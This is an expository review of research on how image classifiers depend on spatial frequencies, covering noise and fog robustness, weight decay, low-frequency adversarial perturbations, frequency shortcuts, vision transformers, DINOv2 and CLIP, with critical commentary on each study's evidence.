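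Still, a corruption's frequency range doesn't always predict how training will affect accuracy on it. *FastDINOv2* (2025), a paper on training image models faster without labels, classes frost as a low-frequency corruption, along with fog, contrast and brightness. Yet Modas's low-pass training raised accuracy under frost from 75.5% to 86.9%.

### Noise with the spectrum of fog

If training on noise protects a network at the frequencies the noise contains, training on noise with fog's spectrum should protect it from fog. Yin and colleagues tried this on CIFAR-10. They measured the typical strength of the fog corruption at each frequency and generated random noise to match:

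fog noise = Σ n_ij · U_ij, with each n_ij drawn from N(0, σ_ij²),

where U_ij is the wave at frequency (i, j) and σ_ij matches the strength of fog at that frequency. Accuracy on the fog corruption fell at every severity.

| Fog severity | Standard network | Trained on fog noise |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96.06% | 90.90% |
| 2 | 94.84% | 87.26% |
| 3 | 93.95% | 81.20% |
| 4 | 90.72% | 71.75% |
| 5 | 74.29% | 46.26% |

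The training made the network more robust to single low-frequency waves, as measured by its Fourier heat map, but less robust to fog, even though fog's energy is also at low frequencies. This result is hard to explain by frequency content alone.

Yin and colleagues suggest that a network can learn to ignore high frequencies more easily than low ones, which carry most of the energy in natural images. This explains why the remedy might not help, but it explains less clearly why the remedy did so much harm.

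Part of the answer may be that a corruption's spectrum doesn't show how the corruption relates to the image. Multiplying the contrast by a factor c between 0 and 1 moves every pixel towards the average brightness, so the change is −(1 − c) times the difference between the image and its average brightness. This change is mostly low-frequency only because the image is. If a linear classifier ignores average brightness and has no constant term, its score is multiplied by c, so the predicted class stays the same however large the change is. Random noise with the same spectrum could easily change the prediction.

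A real network trained on noise would probably benefit from ignoring patterns fainter than the noise. Fog and low contrast make the whole image fainter, which may push useful patterns below that level. This would explain the harm from training on fog noise and some of the harm from training on Gaussian noise, without any shift from high to low frequencies. One could test this by lowering the contrast of only the high frequencies. If faintness is the problem, a network trained on Gaussian noise should also do badly on those images.

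Training on a wider range of corruptions also did little to improve accuracy in fog. Yin and colleagues trained each network on twelve corruptions at once and tested it on another that was left out. Accuracy under pixelation rose from 73.2% to 93.7% and under low contrast from 82.3% to 90.2%, but in fog only from 90.0% to 90.6%.

### What more varied training achieved

The trade-off between noise and fog is avoidable. AutoAugment trains on a mixture of image transformations chosen by an automatic search for clean accuracy. Yin and colleagues removed its brightness and contrast changes because they overlapped with the benchmark, and it still raised average accuracy on CIFAR-10-C to 86.1%. Accuracy reached 94.6% in fog and 95.3% under low contrast, and fell slightly only under pixelation. On ImageNet-C, AutoAugment raised accuracy both in fog (to 65.3%) and under Gaussian noise (to 58.0%),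 though training on noise worked better against noise.

Modas compares later methods on the full ImageNet-C with a ResNet-50. His baseline is lower than the 50.9% reported by Yin and colleagues, who used only 12 of the 15 corruptions and avoided the benchmark's image compression.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy on ImageNet-C |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 76.1% | 38.1% |
| AugMix (blends of several altered copies) | 77.5% | 48.3% |
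| DeepAugment (images altered by other networks) | 76.7% | 52.6% |
| PRIME (random filters, warps and colour changes) | 77.0% | 55.0% |
| DeepAugment and PRIME | 75.5% | 59.9% |

Results for PRIME, a method proposed by Modas and his co-authors, show that training corruptions need to match test corruptions only loosely. On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, PRIME's colour changes alone raised accuracy under noise from 27.3% to 67.4%, although PRIME never adds noise to an image. Modas found that blending the colour-changed copies can produce images that look noisy. Random filters alone raised accuracy on the weather corruptions from 54.8% to 66.6%.

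Small networks still have low accuracy on corrupted images. *Suppress and Diversify* (2026) reports raising a ResNet-18's accuracy on ImageNet-C from 32.9% to 34.9%. Pushing a network towards low frequencies still tends to reduce its accuracy in fog. In *Promoting Shape Bias in CNNs* (2025), this raised a ResNet-18's average accuracy on CIFAR-10-C by 0.3 points but lowered its accuracy in fog from 70.8% to 68.8%.

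### Weight decay, lost resolution and noise

Weight decay, the penalty on large weights that may have helped to remove boundaries from the empty band of low-pass CIFAR-10, is part of most standard training. Lu (2025), in *Frequency Regularization*, asked whether it favours low spatial frequencies. He trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with and without a weight decay of 0.001 and took the Fourier transform of the 3 × 3 filters in its first layer. His measure is the relative drop in their high-frequency energy E during training:

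SSR = (E_initial − E_final) / E_initial.

The result was −4.46 without weight decay and −1.40 with it. Both values are negative because the energy grew, to 5.5 times its initial value without weight decay and 2.4 times with it. Weight decay therefore reduced the growth by a factor of 3.2. Test accuracy rose from 92.03% to 94.46% with weight decay. The network with weight decay also did more than 6% better on images of reduced resolution, but its accuracy fell faster under Gaussian noise.

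Lu concludes that weight decay acts as a low-pass filter. The measure can't establish this, because it doesn't compare high-frequency energy with low-frequency energy. Weight decay shrinks weights in general, and halving every weight in the first layer would cut the high-frequency energy to a quarter without changing the balance of frequencies. In a standard ResNet-18, batch normalization then rescales the layer's output, so halving the weights would have almost no effect on the network's predictions.

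The noise result is also evidence against a low-pass filter, because low-pass filtering improved accuracy under noise in Yin and colleagues' experiments, as did low-pass training in Modas's. A network that gains accuracy at low resolution but loses it under noise must differ in some other way as well. Lu notes that he tested one network on one dataset and analysed only its first layer. Measuring the margins in each band with and without weight decay would answer the question more directly.

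### Low-frequency changes chosen for their effect

The small low-frequency margins have a clearer consequence for deliberate changes. Restricting such a change to low frequencies can make a decision boundary easier to find, but it can't bring the boundary closer, because the margin within a band is never smaller than the unrestricted margin.

Guo, Frank and Weinberger (2018), in *Low Frequency Adversarial Perturbation*, compared unrestricted and low-frequency adversarial changes on a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. Both searches succeeded on every image. The unrestricted changes had a mean squared size of 2.78 × 10⁻⁵ per pixel value. Changes restricted to the lowest eighth of the DCT frequencies in each direction, up to about 14 cycles per image, had a mean squared size of 6.94 × 10⁻⁵. Taking square roots, the low-frequency changes were about 1.6 times as long.

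That is a small penalty for giving up 63 of every 64 dimensions. In a linear classifier, a random subspace of the same size would make the shortest change 8 times as long. Because the values of 1/margin² for perpendicular bands add up to the total, the ratio of the two figures gives the low band's share of the classifier's squared weight:

2.78 / 6.94 ≈ 0.40.

By this rough linear estimate, 1.6% of the dimensions account for 40% of the network's sensitivity. This result agrees with the small low-frequency margins that Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues measured on ImageNet, and it comes from a different search method and a much wider band.

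The same share shows why searching becomes easier. A random change of fixed length spreads itself over all the dimensions it may use. Confined to S of D dimensions, it shifts a linear score by an amount proportional to ‖P_S w‖ / √S, compared with ‖w‖ / √D when it is free to use them all. The ratio is

√0.40 × √64 ≈ 5.

A random low-frequency change would thus have five times the effect of an unrestricted random change of equal length, even though the shortest low-frequency change that alters the classification is 1.6 times as long as the shortest such change overall. Guo and colleagues did find that random low-frequency changes altered the ResNet-50's classification more often, and most often with this band. When restricted to low frequencies, searches that could observe only a network's outputs needed a half to a quarter as many queries. Modas says the margin measurements explain this reduction.

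### Defended and undefended networks

A search that can use the network's gradients already has a direction to follow, so restricting it to low frequencies should help little. The results of Sharma and colleagues for undefended ImageNet networks fit this. Unrestricted changes worked better than low-frequency ones against NASNet, and the restriction did not help when changes computed on one undefended network were transferred to another.

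The result was different for defended networks. The tests used an adversarially trained network, both alone and with each of the four best defences from a 2017 competition placed in front of it. Low-frequency changes succeeded much more often than unrestricted ones against the added defences, and the defended networks were roughly as vulnerable to them as the undefended one. Changes confined to middle, high or random frequencies generally did worse, so the smaller search space does not explain the low-frequency advantage. That advantage disappeared when the adversarially trained network had no added defence and the search had enough steps, because unrestricted changes then succeeded consistently too. This fits the idea that restricting changes to low frequencies makes boundaries easier to find but does not bring them closer.

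The margins may explain why defended networks differ. If adversarial training moves the boundaries away mostly at high frequencies, an unrestricted search can waste effort there, and restricting it to low frequencies loses little. This link is indirect because Sharma and colleagues did not measure margins. They also limited the change to each pixel without accounting for whether people could see it. At 16/255, people could see the low-frequency changes but could still recognise the subject.

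On CIFAR-10, restricting the changes to low frequencies made attacks less effective. Unrestricted changes fooled an adversarially trained network on 54.6% of images, compared with 46.4% for changes restricted to the lowest 16 × 16 frequencies and 26.5% for the lowest 4 × 4. The network misclassifies 12.9% of test images without any attack. Sharma and colleagues argue that such small images don't have a rich enough spectrum for the restriction to help.

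Another possible reason is that adversarial training on CIFAR-10 already covers the low frequencies well. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues found that nearly all the energy of the changes used in that training was at low frequencies. Sharma and colleagues leave open whether ImageNet defences are weak at low frequencies because robustness there is hard to achieve or because training rarely includes such changes. Maiya and colleagues later trained networks against low-frequency attacks and made them robust to those attacks, which favours the second explanation.

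### Does relying on other frequencies make a network robust?

Changing which frequencies a network relies on might improve its robustness. Shao and colleagues have tested this idea most carefully, using seven networks, each matched to a different area of the human visual cortex. Networks matched to later areas were more robust. The controls included networks matched to random signals or to brain responses recorded for the wrong images.

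The near-perfect correlation between robustness and reliance on 28 to 56 cycles per image is based on only ten networks. Networks that relied more on 7 to 14 cycles tended to be less robust (a rank correlation of −0.67), but the correlation was positive in the ranges on either side, so robustness did not simply fall as frequency rose.

The causal test used ResNet-18s trained from scratch on 50 ImageNet classes, with five random starts per condition. The attacks used changes of 1/255 to 7/255 per pixel, and robustness was summarised as the area under the accuracy curve. Relying on 28 to 56 cycles harmed robustness more when the other frequencies were scrambled in more of the training images.

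To judge the modest gain from low-frequency training fairly, Shao and colleagues repeated that training with settings matched to those of the brain-matched networks.

| Low-frequency training | Shift in reliance, compared with brain matching | Robustness |
|---|---|---|
| Below 3.5 cycles per image | About 2 times as large | No better than any brain-matched network |
| Mixture of wider low-pass ranges | Up to 4 times as large | Equal to one mid-ranking brain-matched network |

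If reliance on low frequencies were the main cause of robustness, the larger shifts should have brought larger gains.

Low frequencies still matter for robustness. When Shao and colleagues scrambled only the waves below 3.5 cycles in training, robustness fell more than when they scrambled only those from 28 to 56 cycles. Training on filtered images, a more common method, shifted the network's reliance on different frequencies less cleanly and did not improve robustness. Filtering only removes evidence, whereas scrambling leaves misleading patterns that the network has to learn to ignore.

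Shao and colleagues' explanation is that frequency training teaches a network which frequencies to rely on, but not which features to detect in them. The networks' internal responses support this, since they became hardly any more similar to those of the human visual cortex. They add that their experiments changed frequency reliance only through the training images. A network whose architecture favors low frequencies might behave differently. But if that preference came from a fixed filter at the input, the filter would also alter the gradients that an attack uses, making any gain in robustness harder to interpret.

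## Frequency shortcuts: what the pattern implies for generalisation

Shao and colleagues changed which frequencies networks relied on, and this made the networks only slightly more robust, but the effect on generalisation is a separate question. Standard networks on MNIST and ImageNet respond weakly to fine detail. Whether this helps them generalise depends on where the new images come from. It could help with images from a different camera, since fine detail varies between cameras while the outline of a ship does not.

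### Fine detail that people barely see

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *High-frequency Component Helps Explain the Generalization of Convolutional Neural Networks*, split each image into low-frequency and high-frequency parts. They took the Fourier transform of each colour channel, with the lowest frequencies at the centre, and drew a circle of radius r around that centre. The frequencies inside the circle form the low-frequency part, and the rest form the high-frequency part. On CIFAR-10, r is measured in cycles per image.

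At r = 12, the low-frequency part looks almost identical to the original, and a person can barely make out anything in the high-frequency part. Yet for some test images, a ResNet-18 recognised the original and the high-frequency part but misclassified the low-frequency part. The eight published examples were hand-picked, so they can't show how often this happens, but the standard CIFAR-10 networks failed on most low-pass images, which suggests it isn't rare.

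One explanation is that fine patterns correlate with the objects in a dataset. Using these patterns differs from overfitting, where a network memorises details of individual training images. If the patterns also appear in the test images, a network that uses them will score better on the test, even though people can't see them. But the network will also be less robust. If it classifies an image x correctly but its low-frequency part x_low wrongly, a change of length ‖x − x_low‖ is enough to fool it, although people see hardly any difference between the two.

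Networks still learn the low frequencies first. After one epoch on CIFAR-10, a ResNet-18 classified about 40% of the training images correctly from the frequencies within r = 4. When Wang, Wu and colleagues shuffled the labels, so that the network could only memorise, it learned almost nothing from those frequencies. They conjectured that low frequencies come first because they predict the true labels better, and tested this by training on one part of the spectrum at a time. The table gives accuracy on ordinary test images, where guessing would score 10%.

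| Radius r | Trained on the low-frequency part | Trained on the high-frequency part |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 61.7% | 20.0% |
| 8 | 71.5% | 9.2% |
| 12 | 75.2% | 10.0% |
| 16 | 77.1% | 12.8% |

The right-hand column is weaker evidence than it looks, because a network trained on the high-frequency part of images is then tested on images with strong low-frequency content, which were absent from its training. Its score therefore depends on how well it handles that change as well as on how much it learned. What a network learns from fine detail does generalise to new images when the filter stays the same, as it did for the DenseNet-121 trained on both filtered copies of CIFAR-10.

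The left-hand column supports the claim that high frequencies explain part of ordinary test accuracy. The network reached 85.6% when trained on complete images, 8.5 points more than at r = 16. Some of that gap may come from how the researchers rescaled the filtered images, since a ResNet-18 lost only 4.6 points under a stricter filter in experiments by Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues.

"Generalising better" can also mean either having a smaller gap between training and test accuracy or classifying more new images correctly. Networks trained with larger batches of images were less sensitive to high frequencies and had a smaller gap, but their test accuracy was lower. Ignoring fine detail therefore helped only by the first measure.

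### Which frequencies a network learns first

A frequency shortcut is a small set of frequencies on which a network relies to recognise a class, at the expense of other evidence. Wang, Veldhuis and colleagues (2023), in *What do neural networks learn in image classification?*, asked whether such shortcuts always lie at low frequencies. They divided the spectrum of 32 × 32 images into four bands and built four artificial datasets, each with a different band as the special one:

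- Class 3 contains only the special band.
- Classes 0 and 1 contain only the other three bands, and class 0 also has a fixed pattern of diagonal waves.
- Class 2 contains all four bands.

During the first 500 training steps, a ResNet-18 learned class 3 fastest on all four datasets, even when that class contained only the highest frequencies. The paper concludes that networks first learn whichever frequencies separate the classes best, high or low. This agrees with the results for the swapped-frequency networks, whose margins followed the data.

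When the special band is the highest one, however, class 3 is also the only class with nothing in the three lower bands, so a network that used only low frequencies could recognise class 3 by their absence. The result therefore shows that the network learns distinctive classes first, but not that it used high frequencies to identify class 3.

Among ten ImageNet classes, zebra photographs have unusually high average energy at middle and high frequencies because of the stripes. Hummingbird photographs have unusually low average energy at nearly every frequency. A ResNet-18 learned to recognise both classes early in training.

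### Finding the frequencies a class depends on

To find a shortcut, Wang, Veldhuis and colleagues removed one frequency at a time from all the images of a class and recorded how much the network's loss rose. They ranked the frequencies by that rise and kept the top 5%. Then they filtered the test images of every class to leave only those frequencies, and classified the results with the network.

| Network | Class | Recognised, full images | Recognised, top 5% of frequencies | Other classes given this label, top 5% |
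|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | Zebra | 96% | 80% | 12% |
| ResNet-18 | Container ship | 94% | 54% | 19% |
| VGG-16 | Container ship | 96% | 70% | 42% |
| ResNet-18, stylised training | Siamese cat | 96% | 98% | 55% |

Stylised training replaces the textures of objects so that the network has to learn shapes. It also produced a shortcut, based on the cat's shape, so shortcuts can be shapes as well as textures.

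The last two columns matter equally. Without filtering, at most 1.3% of images from other classes received these labels. After filtering, VGG-16 classified 42% of images from other classes as container ships. The researchers say a class has a shortcut when both figures are high, because the retained frequencies then bias the network towards that class whatever the image shows.

They next collected 700 drawings, paintings, toys and other renditions in ten classes related to the original ones, with fishing vessels replacing container ships and horses replacing zebras. The ResNet-18 classified 42.9% of the fishing vessels correctly, compared with an average of 36.7%, but only 2.9% of the horses. The researchers think the ship shortcut is still present in the new images, which gives a false impression of good generalisation, and that the network fails on horses because the stripes are missing.

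The horse images are a poor test of this. All six networks tested recognised fewer than 6% of them, including the network with stylised training, which recognised only 6% of zebras from the top frequencies and so had no strong zebra shortcut to lose. A horse is also not a zebra, and because the ten classes include ox, "ox" is not obviously a worse answer than "zebra".

### A thousand classes

Wang, Veldhuis and Strisciuglio (2025) estimate in *Do ImageNet-trained models learn shortcuts?* that testing every frequency separately for every class in the full ImageNet would take about 8,500 hours on one graphics processor. They reduced this to 220 hours by searching from coarse to fine.

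The new search cuts the spectrum into large square patches and keeps a random 60% of them. It filters training images to those patches and computes the loss for all classes in parallel. After 500 draws, the best subsets for each class go on to the next stage, which samples 60% of the smaller patches inside them. Six stages and 5,500 draws leave about 5% of the spectrum (0.6⁶ ≈ 0.047). Sampling patches together also finds frequencies that matter only in combination. On the ten-class subset, the new search found strong shortcuts for six classes in a ResNet-18, compared with two for the old method.

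The study examined two convolutional networks, a vision transformer (ViT-B), and CCT, which is a transformer that begins with convolutional layers. For each network, the table shows the number of classes in which the network still recognised more than a given share of the images when only 5% of the frequencies were retained.

| Network | More than 10% | More than 50% | More than 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
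| ResNet-18 | 343 | 22 | 1 |
| ResNet-50 | 421 | 33 | 1 |
| ViT-B | 520 | 54 | 1 |
| CCT | 781 | 142 | 3 |

Weak shortcuts are common, but very strong ones are rare. ResNet-18 recognised more than 90% of the filtered photographs in only one class, "window screen", where it recognised 94% of the filtered photographs and 66% of the complete ones.

That example also shows a weakness in the 2025 criterion, which drops the check on other classes' images. A photograph reduced to a few frequencies becomes a repeating pattern, which may look like a mesh whatever the photograph showed. If the network classifies most filtered images as window screens, it will classify nearly all the actual window screens correctly without any shortcut specific to them.

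Wang, Veldhuis and Strisciuglio then compared classes with and without shortcuts on several kinds of test image:

| Test images | Classes with shortcuts, compared with the others |
|---|---|
| ImageNet's own test photographs | Better |
| New photographs collected in the same way | Better |
| Photographs with noise, blur or weather effects | Better |
| Photographs attacked with the fast gradient sign method | Better |
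| Black-and-white sketches | About the same |
| Cartoons, paintings, toys and other renditions | Worse |

They attribute the pattern to texture. Most of the shortcuts correspond to textures, which are preserved in new photographs and largely preserved under noise and small attacks, but are lost in cartoons. The results on photographs for CCT, which had the most shortcut classes, fit this explanation. CCT was about as accurate as ResNet-50 on ordinary photographs (80.6% and 80.1%) and on newly collected ones (74.8% and 74.2%), but clearly more accurate on corrupted ones (57.7% and 48.9%). They think shortcuts do little harm when a network also learns other features.

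The comparison between classes doesn't isolate the effect of shortcuts. Some classes are easier to classify, and an easy class is likely to have both high accuracy and some recognisable content in 5% of its frequencies. Differences in difficulty explain the reversal on renditions less readily, so the reversal is better evidence that shortcuts affect generalisation. The comparison between CCT and ResNet-50 is weaker evidence, because the two models differ in much more than their shortcuts.

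It is also unclear whether "texture" is the right word. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) suppressed shape, texture or colour in images, whereas earlier tests had set these cues against one another. They found that convolutional networks relied mainly on local shape, such as the outline of a small part of an object. A small set of frequencies could carry repeated local shapes as easily as texture, and redrawing an image as a cartoon changes both.

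### When the shortcut is at low frequencies

Most of the shortcuts discussed so far involve fine patterns, but networks can also rely too much on coarse ones. Şirin and colleagues found that their networks, when classifying images of tissue, textiles and ground, got most of their accuracy from a few of the lowest frequencies, although they could have classified the images better using finer detail. Removing low frequencies from both the training and test images raised accuracy by up to 10%, even though the images had no fog or other corruption.

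Their figures for 40 types of ground show how small the culprit can be. They removed DCT coefficients one diagonal at a time, starting with each colour channel's average brightness. Averaged over six training settings, a ResNet-50 scored as follows:

| Lowest diagonals removed | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 69.0% |
| 1 | 76.0% |
| 4 | 76.8% |

The first diagonal contains one coefficient per channel, so almost the whole gain comes from hiding the image's average colour. The network did not learn to disregard this colour, although it could have, and the colour probably depends on the light and the camera as much as on the ground.

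On tissue images, the same treatment raised accuracy from 84% to 88%. On CIFAR-10 the gain was 0.6 points, only a little more than the variation between runs. For satellite images and pictures of galaxies, which mix shape and texture, accuracy fell by about 1% on ordinary test images but rose by 3% to 7% on corrupted ones. Strong reliance on low frequencies can therefore improve accuracy on one test set and reduce it on another.

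### Photographs that their own detail spoils

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Jammers*, looked in unaltered photographs for high-frequency content that helps or misleads a network. They compared a standard ResNet-50 with one adversarially trained at Euclidean radius 1, using the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet. Both networks were right on 33,071 images and both were wrong on 9,787. Only the standard network was right on 5,002, and only the adversarially trained one was right on the remaining 2,140, which they call "jammed".

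Low-pass filtering raised the standard network's accuracy on one group of photographs and lowered it on the other. The network had recognised none of the jammed photographs, but it recognised 31.8% of them after the filter removed frequencies above 50 cycles per image. On the photographs that only the standard network had got right, its accuracy fell from 100% to 23.7% when the filter removed everything above 30 cycles.

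The selection partly explains both changes, since accuracy can only rise in a group that starts at 0% and fall in one that starts at 100%. If many of these photographs lie close to a decision boundary, almost any change to the images will move some of them across it. Cropping 2% of the image had this effect, removing 738 photographs from the jammed group and adding 873 others. A useful control would be to count how many of the photographs that both networks misclassified are classified correctly after filtering.

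Using the filter as a remedy would do much more harm than good. At 50 cycles it rescues about 680 jammed photographs, but about 4,900 of the photographs that both networks had recognised are no longer recognised, which lowers accuracy on that group to 85.1%. Wang, Wu and colleagues had seen the same imbalance in object detection, where low-pass filtering improved the detection of some objects in 1,684 of 5,000 images but lowered the overall score from 35.6% to 27.5%.

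Zhang and colleagues also combined the high frequencies of jammed photographs with the low frequencies of photographs that both networks recognised. The network gave the combined image the jammed photograph's wrong label in only 0.17% of cases. They conclude that high-frequency detail misleads the network only when it lines up with the image it came from. A low figure was likely anyway, because the network recognised most of the second set of photographs without any high frequencies. But the result is evidence against a misleading pattern that works on any image.

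### Networks trained on one band

Luo (2025), in *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks*, trained a ResNet-18 on three versions of STL-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes. One version kept all the frequencies, one only those below 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, and one only those above. Luo replaced the removed frequencies with those of other, randomly chosen training images, so that they were no help in identifying the class.

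The network trained on low frequencies and the one trained on high frequencies both reached high accuracy on the training images. On new images, the high-frequency network did badly, while the low-frequency network generalised better and was also more robust to noise. Of the evidence here, this result most favours ignoring fine detail.

The STL-10 experiment is also a hard test of fine detail, because the network trained on the high band had to find a faint signal under strong, misleading shapes. STL-10 has only 5,000 labelled training images, which makes memorising easy. Yin and colleagues' high-pass ImageNet networks did generalise, but they had far more training images and the low band was left empty. The STL-10 result shows that low frequencies are easier to learn from, but it doesn't rule out that high frequencies carry information that generalises. Luo adds that low frequencies alone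 are not enough for high accuracy.

### Does a far boundary at high frequencies mean better generalisation?

There is a reasonable argument that a classifier should generalise better when its decision boundary is far from the training images, because small differences between a training image and a new one won't change the answer. In *Spectral Bias in Practice*, Fridovich-Keil (2021) found that changes to training that raised CIFAR-10 accuracy tended to produce functions that vary more slowly near the examples of each class, though faster overall. But this finding is about the frequencies of the learned function, not those of the images, so it gives no reason to prefer a distant boundary in one band of spatial frequencies.

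The inference fails on new photographs from the same source. Adversarial training enlarges the margins most at high frequencies, and the networks that Zhang and colleagues compared show how accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs changes as the training radius grows.

| Network | Standard | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1 | Radius 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 69.8% | 65.5% | 62.3% | 53.1% |
| ResNet-50 | 76.2% | 73.2% | 70.4% | 62.8% |
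| WideResNet-50-2 | 78.5% | 75.1% | 73.4% | 66.9% |

Adversarial training changes a network in many other ways, so the table doesn't prove that the larger high-frequency margins caused the losses in accuracy. It does show that larger high-frequency margins don't always come with better accuracy. MNIST is a mild exception, since low-pass training didn't reduce accuracy there. The inference is contradicted most directly by images of tissue, textiles and ground, where networks improved when they had to use finer detail.

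Corrupted images support it only in part, since training that reduced sensitivity to high frequencies helped under noise but often hurt in fog.

Results on drawings and other renditions, which leave out much of the fine pattern that shortcuts depend on, give this idea some support. Training on stylised images raised a ResNet-18's average accuracy on the 700 renditions from 36.7% to 48.7%. However, this training targets texture, and a coarse texture, such as a zebra's stripes in a close-up, lies at fairly low frequencies. A network could therefore have a very distant decision boundary at high frequencies and still depend on the stripes.

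Relying on low frequencies can reduce a classifier's accuracy on photographs with unfamiliar backgrounds. Şirin and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on everyday subjects photographed against four kinds of background, such as grass or rock, and tested it on another kind. Removing low frequencies raised accuracy by 8% in one test and 4% in a second, and also helped in seven other combinations of backgrounds. A background is usually a broad area of colour and shade, so a network that relies mainly on coarse content learns the background along with the subject.

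## Vision transformers, CLIP and vision-language models

The 2020 measurements of the margin in each frequency band used convolutional networks trained on labelled images to recognise a fixed list of classes. Many newer image models do without at least one of the convolutions, the labels and the fixed list, and any of these changes could move the decision boundaries.

There is less reason to expect a vision transformer to favour particular frequencies at its input than a convolutional network. ViT-B/16, a common size, divides a 224 × 224-pixel photograph into 196 patches of 16 × 16 pixels and turns each patch into a list of 768 numbers. A colour patch also has 768 pixel values, so this step can keep every frequency, whereas pooling discards some. Later layers may still favour some frequencies. *FastDINOv2* cites earlier work in which self-attention, the step that mixes information between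 patches, acted as a low-pass filter.

### Transformers trained on labels

On ImageNet, middle frequencies matter to a standard transformer, as they do to convolutional networks. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* compares the spectra of adversarial changes made to images to fool a standard ViT-B/16, an adversarially trained one, and a simple classifier that used a diffusion model's features. Each pixel value could change by up to 4/255. Of the three models, the standard ViT-B/16 relied most strongly on middle frequencies, though its own spectrum didn't necessarily peak there.

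The researchers rescaled all three spectra to run from 0 to 1, so this comparison shows only their shapes. An unrestricted attack shows which frequencies the most effective change uses, but not how far away the boundary is at other frequencies.

On small images, the low-frequency part of an adversarial change seems to harm transformers more than convolutional networks. *Intriguing Frequency Interpretation of Adversarial Robustness for CNNs and ViTs* tested four convolutional networks and three transformers (ViT-B/16, Swin-B and DeiT-B) on low-pass filtered CIFAR-10 images, with adversarial changes of up to 8/255 per pixel. As the filter let more frequencies through, the convolutional networks' accuracy on attacked images rose to about 40%, then fell to zero. With only low frequencies present, they did almost equally well on attacked and unattacked images, while the transformers did 10 to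 20 percentage points worse on the attacked ones. The contrast also appeared on CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, and with four attack methods.

The paper concludes that attacks on transformers work through low and middle frequencies, and attacks on convolutional networks through middle and high ones. Two other explanations are possible. A model that stays more accurate under heavy filtering has more accuracy to lose at the low end, so the gap appears sooner. Image size could also matter, since these transformers normally take 224-pixel images. A CIFAR-10 image enlarged to that size has almost nothing above 16 cycles per image, a seventh of the new maximum, so everything useful in it would count as low-frequency.

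### DINOv2 and training on small images first

DINOv2 trains transformers without labels by teaching them to produce matching outputs for different crops of the same image. For the first 75% of the epochs, *FastDINOv2* applies this method to images shrunk from 224 to 112 pixels, which removes the high frequencies. It then switches to full-size images.

The main experiments used a small transformer, ViT-S/16, and 100 ImageNet classes. The researchers froze each network, trained a linear classifier on its output and tested it on corrupted images. For the results in the last column, they also replaced random patches of the full-size training images with noisy versions.

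| Corruption | Standard DINOv2 | Small images first | Small images first, noisy patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.6% | 78.4% | 78.4% |
| Contrast | 51.5% | 55.2% | 56.1% |
| Fog | 47.1% | 48.2% | 47.9% |
| Gaussian blur | 44.4% | 41.9% | 44.4% |
| Gaussian noise | 32.1% | 29.6% | 57.5% |
| Average of all corruptions | 46.8% | 46.6% | 52.9% |

Starting training with low-frequency images made the network slightly better under low contrast and fog, and slightly worse under noise. The paper's text describes this as a bias towards high frequencies, although one table caption calls it a low-frequency bias. A high-frequency bias fits the results better, but most of the differences are only one to four points.

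Training mostly on low frequencies surprisingly produces a preference for high ones, perhaps because shrinking an image differs from blurring it. A pattern with 40 cycles per image is moderately coarse at 224 pixels, but close to the finest possible at 112. The first-stage images therefore contain useful detail right up to the limit of the pixel grid, and the network may keep responding to very fine patterns when the images get larger. Training on blurred 224-pixel images instead would test this.

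The noisy patches raised accuracy under Gaussian noise by 25 points over standard DINOv2 without reducing accuracy in fog, avoiding the trade-off that Yin and colleagues found when they added noise to whole images. In the larger experiment, with a ViT-B/16 trained on all of ImageNet, the method did not lower the average error on corrupted images, which was 56.7%, compared with 56.5% for standard DINOv2.

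### CLIP: a budget eight times as large at low frequencies

The strongest evidence against a general low-frequency pattern comes from CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021. CLIP has an image encoder and a text encoder, trained on captioned images, that each turn their input into a list of numbers called an embedding. To classify an image, a user writes a caption for each class, such as "a photo of a dog", and picks the one whose embedding is closest in direction to the image's. This is called zero-shot classification because CLIP was not trained on that particular list of classes.

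*Contrastive Spectral Rectification* (Nie, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) attacked CLIP with changes confined to chosen frequency bands. Low-frequency changes needed a budget of 16/255 per pixel to do as much damage as high-frequency changes did at 2/255. At 16/255, the low-frequency changes were visible as wavy patterns.

Other measurements in the paper support this result. The researchers searched each frequency band for the change that moved an image's embedding the most. Changes in a band labelled 0–30 moved it little, particularly at perturbation budgets below 4/255, while changes at middle and high frequencies moved it far. On ImageNet, middle and high frequencies accounted for 89% to 95% of the gradient's energy in four versions of the image encoder, all transformers.

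Filtering confirmed that attacks not restricted to a frequency band depend on high frequencies. Pixel changes of at most 1/255 reduced the ImageNet accuracy of a ViT-B/16 CLIP from 63.9% to zero. A low-pass filter raised it to 30.5%, but lowered accuracy on unattacked images by about six points.

Coarse changes can also affect CLIP, however. An attack that altered the colours of the whole image reduced CLIP's accuracy to 2.2%, and the effect persisted after low-pass filtering. The attack wasn't limited to small changes in each pixel, so it doesn't show that a decision boundary is close to the original images.

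Nie and colleagues also give a mathematical argument for why low-frequency attacks are inefficient. Let G be a low-pass filter, P = I − G the part of the image it removes, and J the matrix of the encoder's slopes. They consider a force that pulls an image's embedding towards that of its low-pass version, and show that its inner product with an adversarial change δ is about

−‖J P δ‖².

This is negative, so the force opposes the attack. But the derivation assumes that δ lies mostly at high frequencies. If the filter leaves δ intact, Pδ is zero and the force no longer opposes the attack. The argument therefore explains why filtering undoes high-frequency attacks, but not why low-frequency attacks need a larger budget.

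### Does CLIP contradict the ImageNet margins?

The two results could both be true of the same network. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues compared blocks of equal size, whereas the CLIP comparison sets a narrow low-frequency band against much wider ones. Suppose a linear classifier has a margin of 1 in the lowest 16 × 16 block of the DCT table and a margin of 8 in each of the other 195 blocks. Its margin in all 195 together is

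8 / √195 ≈ 0.57.

Each higher-frequency block alone has a boundary eight times as far away, but the higher frequencies together have the nearer boundary.

The size effect could be large for CLIP. If 0–30 means a circle with a radius of 30 cycles per image, the circle contains 5.6% of the waves at 224 × 224 pixels. For a linear classifier with equal weight on every wave, the change needed to reach the decision boundary would then be about four times as long using only waves inside the circle as using only waves outside it.

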